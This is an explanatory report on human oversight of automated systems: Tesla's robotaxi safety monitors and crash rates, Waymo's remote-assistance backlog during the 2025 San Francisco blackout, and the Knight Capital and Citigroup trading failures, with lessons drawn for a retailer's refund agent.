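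The jump in August partly reflects corrected data. The tracker had also recorded only 170 trips by those 54 cars in two weeks, about three per car, so it probably missed most of the service and perhaps some of the cars. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) put the number of Tesla robotaxis at 1,000, but that is a rounded estimate of how many vehicles a complaint concerns, and it doesn't show how many were carrying passengers.

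Mileage also gives a rough indication of how many cars run without a monitor. Tesla announced on 3 September that its cars had driven more than a million miles without one, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A newsletter writer critical of Tesla puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). If each car drove 200 miles a day, the miles added in September would take somewhat under 200 cars across all of Tesla's cities.

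### What left with the monitor

Tesla moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat for the launch, according to Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total*. But O'Kane (2026) reports in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* that a monitor was behind the wheel during two crashes in Austin. Someone in the passenger seat can grab the steering wheel but cannot reach the brake pedal, whereas Uber's operator was supposed to keep a foot just above it.

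A monitor could also notice trouble and call remote assistance, the staff who help cars from elsewhere. Tesla said in a March 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that these staff connect to a car only when its software or a rider asks for help. Without a monitor, a mistake that the software does not recognise may go unnoticed unless a passenger reports it. A passenger who notices a mistake in a Cybercab cannot take over the steering, because the car has no steering wheel.

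### What 14 crashes in 800,000 miles can show

By mid-January 2026, the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compares this with Tesla's safety report, in which the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. On that comparison, the robotaxis crashed four times as often.

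Fourteen crashes is a small sample, so chance could have shifted the estimate considerably. Assuming crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a true average of 23.5 crashes over that distance would produce 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 7.65 would produce 14 or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 800,000 miles by each average gives a 95% range of roughly one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles. Even the upper end is less than half of 229,000 miles, so bad luck alone can't explain the gap. Either the cars crashed more often than people do or the two figures measure different things.

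The estimate is also weak evidence about cars without a monitor. As Electrek points out, every mile behind it had a person on board who could intervene, and that person may have prevented other crashes. By the rule of three, cars without monitors would have needed about 687,000 miles of their own (3 × 229,000) without a crash to show a rate better than one per 229,000. Five cars each driving 200 miles a day would take almost two years to cover that distance. A single crash would raise the requirement to about 1.1 million miles.

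Tesla therefore could not have waited for proof from a handful of cars. Starting with so few did limit the harm, but only while the fleet stayed small. At one crash per 57,000 miles, five cars would have about one crash every two months between them, and most of the earlier crashes had been at low speed.

### Why the comparison with human drivers is disputed

Companies must tell the regulator about many minor incidents that a human driver would never report. Tesla's 14 crashes included two in which a car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. A later federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a car in Dallas driving over a pothole at 29 mph. The incident counts as an injury crash because a passenger claimed to have sought medical care.

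Estimates of how often human drivers crash vary just as much. Critics also use a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes Tesla's crash rate look about nine times as high, but EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) notes that this human rate covers only crashes recorded by police. Electrek includes unreported crashes and puts the human rate closer to one per 200,000 miles.

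Raw crash counts can be misleading, as the figures for Waymo, Tesla's main rival, show. EV Powered gives Waymo one reported crash per 98,000 miles, which would be more than twice the rate Tesla gives for the average human driver. Yet Gioino reports that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones than human drivers over 127 million miles. Waymo's rate is also just inside the 95% range for Tesla's, so Tesla's 14 crashes do not quite rule out that the two companies' cars crashed at the same rate. However, Waymo's cars had no monitors in them.

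Fault is also disputed. When Tesla began removing the monitors, outsiders could not judge who was at fault in its crashes, because it was the only company that withheld every crash description as confidential business information. In May 2026 it released the descriptions of all 17 crashes up to March. O'Kane reports that in most of them another vehicle had hit the Tesla, and EVWire calculates an average speed of 5.9 mph. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, wrote that the descriptions largely cleared Tesla of fault and made its safety record look better.

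That is a good argument against blaming the software for all 14 crashes. But the human rates also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so anyone who removes such crashes from Tesla's total has to remove them from the human total too.

The mileage is also uncertain. The 800,000 figure is extrapolated from a chart in Tesla's financial results, which EVXL reads as showing about 700,000 miles through November 2025. An earlier article, *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, gives about 500,000 from the same chart. Tesla had announced 250,000 miles by early November. If both that figure and the 700,000 were right, the fleet would have driven nearly twice as far in four weeks as in the previous four months, so the two figures probably measure different things. If the true total in mid-January was 600,000 miles, the rate was one crash per 43,000 miles.

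### The record without monitors

Motorhead counts 43 crashes up to the end of September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. He calls this a surge, but the cars were also driving much further, and they crashed less often per mile. They crashed about once per 42,000 miles up to late July and about once per 100,000 miles over the next two months.

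Over the whole period, there were 24 crashes in nearly two million miles, or about one per 80,000 miles, with a 95% range of roughly 55,000 to 130,000. This overlaps with the range for the cars with monitors, so removing the monitors did not visibly raise the crash rate. The monitors may still have been preventing crashes, because other differences could have offset their removal. The software had changed in the meantime, and the cars without monitors may have had easier trips. According to Electrek, in July Tesla was still not using faster roads without someone in the car.

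Tesla could have separated these effects by assigning monitors to a random half of its cars, much as the Swedish breast screening trial used random assignment, and running all the cars on the same streets with the same software. The monitors could also have recorded how often they stepped in, which would have provided evidence much faster than counting crashes.

Two million miles are also too few to say much about serious injuries, which are much rarer than minor crashes. One of the 24 crashes sent someone to hospital, as did one of the 19 with a monitor. The Cybercab has had eight reported crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but four involved supervised versions with a steering wheel and pedals. Most of the eight seem to have been minor. Tesla at first kept the Cybercab off the road after 11 p.m., but by November it was offering rides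 day and night in all its cities.

Tesla defends its approach by citing its caution and its wider safety statistics. Musk said in April 2026 that "making sure things are completely safe" was the main limit on the service's growth. Tesla executives have also said that its driving software is ten times safer than a human. That claim mostly concerns customers' cars, in which a driver must watch the road, so it reflects the safety of the software and a human driver together. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), two senators object that Tesla compares new cars with the whole American fleet and mixes different kinds of crash in its comparisons. They also object that Tesla checks only the five seconds before a crash to see whether the software was driving, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

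### Crashes with a remote operator driving

A member of Tesla's remote staff was driving in two of the crashes that the company described in May 2026. Both happened in Austin, with a safety monitor but no passengers on board.

In July 2025 a car stopped on a street and did not move forward again, so the monitor asked for help. The remote operator took control, sped up, turned left, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. An earlier list of Tesla's reports includes a collision with a fixed object that month, at the same speed, that caused a minor injury. If that is the same crash, the injured person was probably the monitor.

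In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front wing and a tyre.

In its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. Operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the system then caps their speed at 10 mph. Both crashes still happened within that cap, though it limited the damage. Remote operators also see the street with a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 9 mph travels about four feet in that time. Tesla did not disclose its own delay.

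Like the operators Bainbridge described, the remote operators took over only once the software was stuck, and they had not been watching the scene before then. The safety monitor in each car had a better view but did not prevent the crash. Perhaps each monitor assumed that the remote operator had seen the obstacle.

A third such crash followed in Houston in May 2026, when a remote operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead counts five such crashes up to September. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions, so the share that end in a crash is unknown.

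Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. This is useful because a car blocking a road can also cause a crash. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but do not steer them. They have a tool that can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training. Waymo's approach avoids crashes like the two in Austin, but if advice cannot free a car, it has to wait for someone to come and move it.

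## Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025: more requests than remote staff could answer

Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel and request guidance from remote staff when a situation is ambiguous. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stopped in the road while waiting for an answer. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Tesla's safety monitors in Austin had each looked after a single car, but Waymo's remote staff serve a whole fleet, so they can keep up only while few cars need help at the same time.

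### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not watch the cars continuously and respond only to requests.

As of 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo declined to give the ratio when city politicians asked for it at a hearing in March, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 include a team in the United States that deals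 with collisions and the emergency services.

On an ordinary day, one remote assistant for every 43 cars can be plenty. Waymo gives 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. Even if every ride produced a question, an assistant would have nearly two minutes to answer each.

### The evening of 20 December

The fullest accounts are in two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. The city responded two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from firefighters and emergency dispatchers.

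The outage began at 1:09 p.m. after a fire at a substation and peaked about two hours later, according to the utility's figures in Smart Cities Dive. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can safely cross, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
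| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
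| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off | Waymo |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of these stops, and some cars stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo says the count also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

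The city identified 42 incidents with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes the true number of incidents was much higher because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Waymo's hotline for the emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the overload that left streets blocked made it slower to report them. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's head of emergency management testified that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's executives himself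 and got through almost at once. Dispatchers had faced a similar problem in June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes in total brought no effective response and the mayor had to send a text message.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals at first, while the city's head of emergency management said problems began almost immediately. Both could be right, because a few stuck cars hardly show up in the figures for a fleet of hundreds. But one of those cars was in the way of firefighters at the burning substation.

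Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. It followed its usual practice of letting passengers finish their trips, and the cars then had to find parking or drive back through the gridlock. The online retailer could stop its refund agent with a kill switch and lose little except time, but if Waymo stopped every car at once, they would block the road. Waymo's recovery therefore also depends on people who can reach the cars and move them.

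### Why the queue grew so fast

Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars and can answer 60 requests an hour. In a normal hour each car sends one request, so the assistant receives 40 and has time to spare. During a power outage, each car sends three requests an hour. In the first hour 120 requests arrive and the assistant answers 60. The other 60 are still waiting, so a new request must wait an hour.

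After the blackout ends and requests fall back to 40 an hour, the assistant can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour, so delays would continue for the three hours needed to clear it.

This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, as they might if more cars kept entering the area. With a fixed group of 40 cars, the queue is shorter because a car waiting for an answer does not send another request. The assistant needs 40 minutes to answer each car once. If a car drives for 20 minutes between requests, it therefore waits about 20 minutes for each answer, and half of the cars are stopped at any moment.

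| Driving time between questions | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| 30 minutes | About 10 minutes | About 10 |
| 20 minutes | About 20 minutes | About 20 |
| 10 minutes | About 30 minutes | About 30 |

The first row, which covers ordinary days, allows for some chance bunching of requests. When the cars send requests twice as often, the wait becomes about four times as long. A company that had seen only ordinary days would know only the first row's figures, and might think it had 50% more staff than it needed.

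A large company can send a car's request to any assistant who is free, rather than tying each assistant to particular cars. This shortens the wait on ordinary days because cars usually get into difficulty at different times and for unrelated reasons. It helps far less when one cause means all the cars need help at once, since every assistant is then busy. San Francisco was not the worst case, because only around a quarter of Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars passed through the blackout area. The assistants still fell behind, although those who normally served other cities could presumably help.

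The retailer could have the same problem. Suppose its refund agent normally refers 100 of the day's 1,000 requests to people, and three clerks can decide 300. If the courier's tracking system fails, the agent can no longer confirm any delivery and refers all 1,000. The clerks leave 700 undecided that day, just as if the agent had been switched off. Instead of staffing only for the average day, the retailer would have to work out which single failure could make the agent refer everything, and how many extra clerks it could call in on the same day.

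### Too many questions or too few people

Waymo mostly treats the blackout as a problem with how often its cars requested help. The company wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo promised a software update that would give its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross with less hesitation.

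The 7,000 crossings are a fair point in Waymo's favour. Even if all 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have had no such stop.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems. That would have been around 5 p.m. by Waymo's account, 55 minutes before the actual suspension, and possibly more than three and a half hours before it by the city's account.

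The two explanations are compatible, because a queue grows when there are too many questions for the people available. But Koopman's explains more of the delay in stopping, because a sharp rise in requests is easy to detect automatically and Waymo added an alert for it only after the blackout. The event also wasn't very unusual. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

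The order in which the assistants answered may also have mattered. In photographs, some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand in a line, the four at the back can't move until the first one does, even if their requests are answered. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused delays well beyond those from a shortage of staff. Waymo has since told the city that it now has a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

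At the hearing, Waymo's representative began with the company's safety record. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common. The comparison method has passed peer review, according to Quartz, though analysts note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

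Those figures count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything. Having cars stop and request help when unsure may even help keep the crash rate low while making mass stoppages more likely. The comparison also excludes freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

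### How often cars ask, and what happens when the answer is wrong

An outsider would need to know how often the cars request help to judge whether 70 assistants are enough. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this information: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to provide it, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in March. On 9 January, Waymo had also declined to tell the state commission how many cars stalled during the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later.

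Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote assistants abroad. Those assistants need a local driving licence but not an American one. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way signal delay between car and assistant ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. No federal standard sets a limit. Such delays could matter if a car needs advice in a sudden emergency, but in San Francisco the cars and dispatchers waited minutes because nobody was free to answer. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on a law to cover the location and qualifications of remote assistants, signal delays and reporting.

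An incident in Austin casts doubt on every company's assurance to Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

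The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing cannot explain the mistake. The NTSB's preliminary account does not yet give a probable cause, but the car had stopped on its own and moved off only after the assistant gave it the wrong answer. More assistants would not have helped here, though they would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. A company that rushes its assistants to keep a queue short might get more wrong answers.

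### What Waymo changed, and what stopped its cars in 2026

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in cars' questions about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training.

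Waymo would not say when it would have more people to respond. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted the company to be able to bring in many more workers during emergencies. He said a new state law allows 30 seconds for a response, and contrasted that with the 50 minutes dispatchers had faced. The SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. By 30 November 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, all of which it recalled that day to fix their behaviour around closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would serve about 64 cars, but it may have hired more.

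The new software handles dark traffic signals, but the next large stoppage had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow. Remote assistants can't move a car with an empty battery, so this time the company needed people on the street. The mayor then asked the state for tougher rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies. Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking the emergency services, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

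Waymo acted sooner when a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026. It said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet left fewer cars to rescue. This is probably the most useful precaution when a company can foresee trouble, but a substation fire or an earthquake comes without such warning.

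A fault inside the system can also stop many cars at once. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. The system repeatedly disconnected his calls for help from the car's screen, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. In response, China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

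## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading release without a second check

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the American broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and contained no AI, but the case is relevant to AI because the software controlled live trading and acted faster than people could follow. It also kept trading, unlike Waymo's cars, which stopped and waited when their remote staff fell behind.

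The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the failure. The fullest account is its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### How the old code came back

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges.

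Such a router has to stop sending child orders once the customer's order is complete. An old function called Power Peg did this with a counter that added up the shares traded so far. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the customer's order was complete.

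In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's yes-or-no flag. A "yes" sent an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

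Companies release software in steps to find faults while the damage is still small. Knight installed its new code over several days, but these steps could reveal little because the exchange's programme had not begun, so the code presumably had no eligible orders to process. Knight then started using the code on every server on the same morning. A real staged handover would have sent the first orders to one server, with a low limit on what that server could trade.

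### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of staff messages that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Someone could have repaired the server during the almost hour and a half before it made any bad trades.

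After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. According to an SEC press release (2013), the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In its formal order, the SEC counted 4 million completed trades, which is about 1,500 a second, or 19,000 for each customer order. The number of orders sent may therefore have been higher still.

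Knight unintentionally ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, and in 74 others it had sold $3.15 billion more than it owned. Its eventual loss came to about $10 million per minute of trading. Other investors were also affected, since in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of trading.

As the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large position had come from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

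Knight therefore noticed the failure early and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop it. The previous October, it had lost nearly $7.5 million in another incident and stayed in business. At $10 million a minute, the router lost that much in about 45 seconds, so serious harm probably came too quickly for anyone to diagnose the problem first.

### Why the rollback made things worse

That morning, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Staff probably suspected it because it was the latest change. But removing it brought the old code back into use, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". Power Peg could now run on all eight servers. If new orders were spread evenly across them, up to eight times as many orders would have set off the fault. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened, so it is unknown how much of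 the loss the rollback caused.

Google's advice to roll back before looking for the cause works only if the earlier version is still safe. Knight's old code had been harmless in July because no order switched it on, but by the time of the rollback, orders were doing so. The online retailer could make the same mistake if its warehouse changed the product codes and the refund agent began to misread them. Going back to last month's agent would not help, because that version would misread the new codes too.

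A rehearsal would probably have exposed the problem. If technicians had removed the new code from a test server and sent it a few orders with the flag set, Power Peg would have started there. Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the bad trades whichever server was at fault. It would also have delayed genuine orders, since the router handled about 1% of American share trading, but the delays would have cost far less than the bad trades.

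Rehearsals carry risks too. Knight lost $7.5 million in 2011 after one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### How much a second check was worth

The SEC concluded that a double-check of the release could have found the missed server and prevented the failure. This seems right, because comparing eight servers is a short, well-defined task, unlike watching the road for hours as Uber's operators had to. A program could compare the files on all the servers even more reliably.

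The finance professor Jayanth Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considers the missing check perhaps the least serious of three failures. He thinks the worst was the untested change in 2005, and he also faults Knight for leaving unused code in place from 2003. If Knight had fixed either one, the missed server would have done much less damage. But a company can rarely be sure its software has no such old faults, and a second check at each release takes little work.

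Varma also rejects the SEC's complaint that the router lacked adequate controls of its own. Earlier systems had already checked the customers' orders, and he compares a further check to making every part of a program check the password again. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the 212 customer orders were genuine and the errors were in the millions of orders the router created from them. A check of the orders leaving the router could have caught those errors. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

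### Limits that do not wait for a person

American brokers already had to have automatic checks. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010 and required full compliance by the end of November 2011. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to exchanges needs controls that block orders that exceed its credit or capital limits, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

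In 2011 Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, and Knight lost about 7% of that. If the router had stopped at $2 million, a 7% loss would have been $140,000. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business too often, but even with a $100 million limit the loss would have been about $7 million. A position limit also caps the loss however long staff take to find the fault.

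The EU later set more detailed safeguards in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The table compares some of them with what Knight had in 2012.

| EU requirement | Knight in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Limits on the number of securities, the orders, the positions and the trading venues before an algorithm goes live | No firm-wide limit that could block orders |
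| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches the system back on | No procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally |
| Alerts within five seconds | A screen that staff had to watch, without automatic alerts |
| A kill switch that cancels all unexecuted orders at once | No clear guidance on when to disconnect |
| Plans for disruptions, including missing staff, with a test every year | No procedures to guide staff in an incident |

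The European Commission requires firms to set the limits before deploying an algorithm because people know least about an algorithm when it is new. The limits work like the £50 cap on the retailer's refund agent, and a firm can raise them as evidence builds up. Firms must also first test that an algorithm works with the exchange's systems, and they must stress-test their own systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months.

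For a system as fast as Knight's, the automatic shutdown is probably the most valuable item in the table, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. Knight's router made an average of about 7,400 trades in the five seconds allowed for an alert, at an eventual cost of around $850,000, and staff would still have had to react after that. A kill switch usually needs someone to press it, and it cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so Knight would have been left with the shares it had already bought.

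Automatic limits catch errors that are unusually large or frequent. The retailer could have its payment system refuse a second refund on the same order and pause the agent once the day's refunds reach twice the normal total. Neither of these limits nor the £50 cap would catch ten wrong £40 refunds a day, because each one looks like an ordinary refund. The retailer still needs clerks to find those.

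### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2022

A Citigroup trader's mistake tested safeguards of this kind in London on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

Two British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. One of them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), traced the order minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024). According to the notice, a price feed was unavailable, so the field the trader used to check the order's value showed the number of units multiplied by minus one. This was −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected apart from the sign.

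A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which traders can override, and the rest were hard blocks, which they cannot. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading to the end, then clicked "OK" on a final window showing a remaining total of about $196 billion.

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
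|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest parts | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some parts because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended others after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |
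| Citigroup actually sold shares | 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Knight had lost almost ten times as much on positions one sixty-seventh the size of Citigroup's order. The blocks were only part of the reason Citigroup lost less. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the whole day, so it would have started slowly even without them.

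Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a hard limit on the total value of such an order. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion in 2022. A similar limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. Citigroup added the missing limit and restored the 5% threshold within 11 days of the error, so neither fix seems to have been difficult.

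### What the monitoring teams missed

Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the order. One was on scheduled leave and had handed over its work eight minutes earlier to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about oversized orders appeared on the monitoring system. The covering desk passed none of them on. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, ringing other trading desks and checking newswires to find out what was wrong.

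The other team didn't see most of the problem because its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* on Citigroup (2024). The team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake about 11 minutes after placing the order, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a different trade correctly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and about three more minutes. The Prudential Regulation Authority called Citigroup's real-time monitoring ineffective.

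This was thinning even though someone on the rota was always responsible for the alerts, because that person's desk did not normally monitor suspended orders from the bank's own traders. The retailer would face the same risk if its refund clerks went on holiday and colleagues from the phone team took over the agent's alerts. It could test this by sending the phone team a false alarm on such a day and timing the response.

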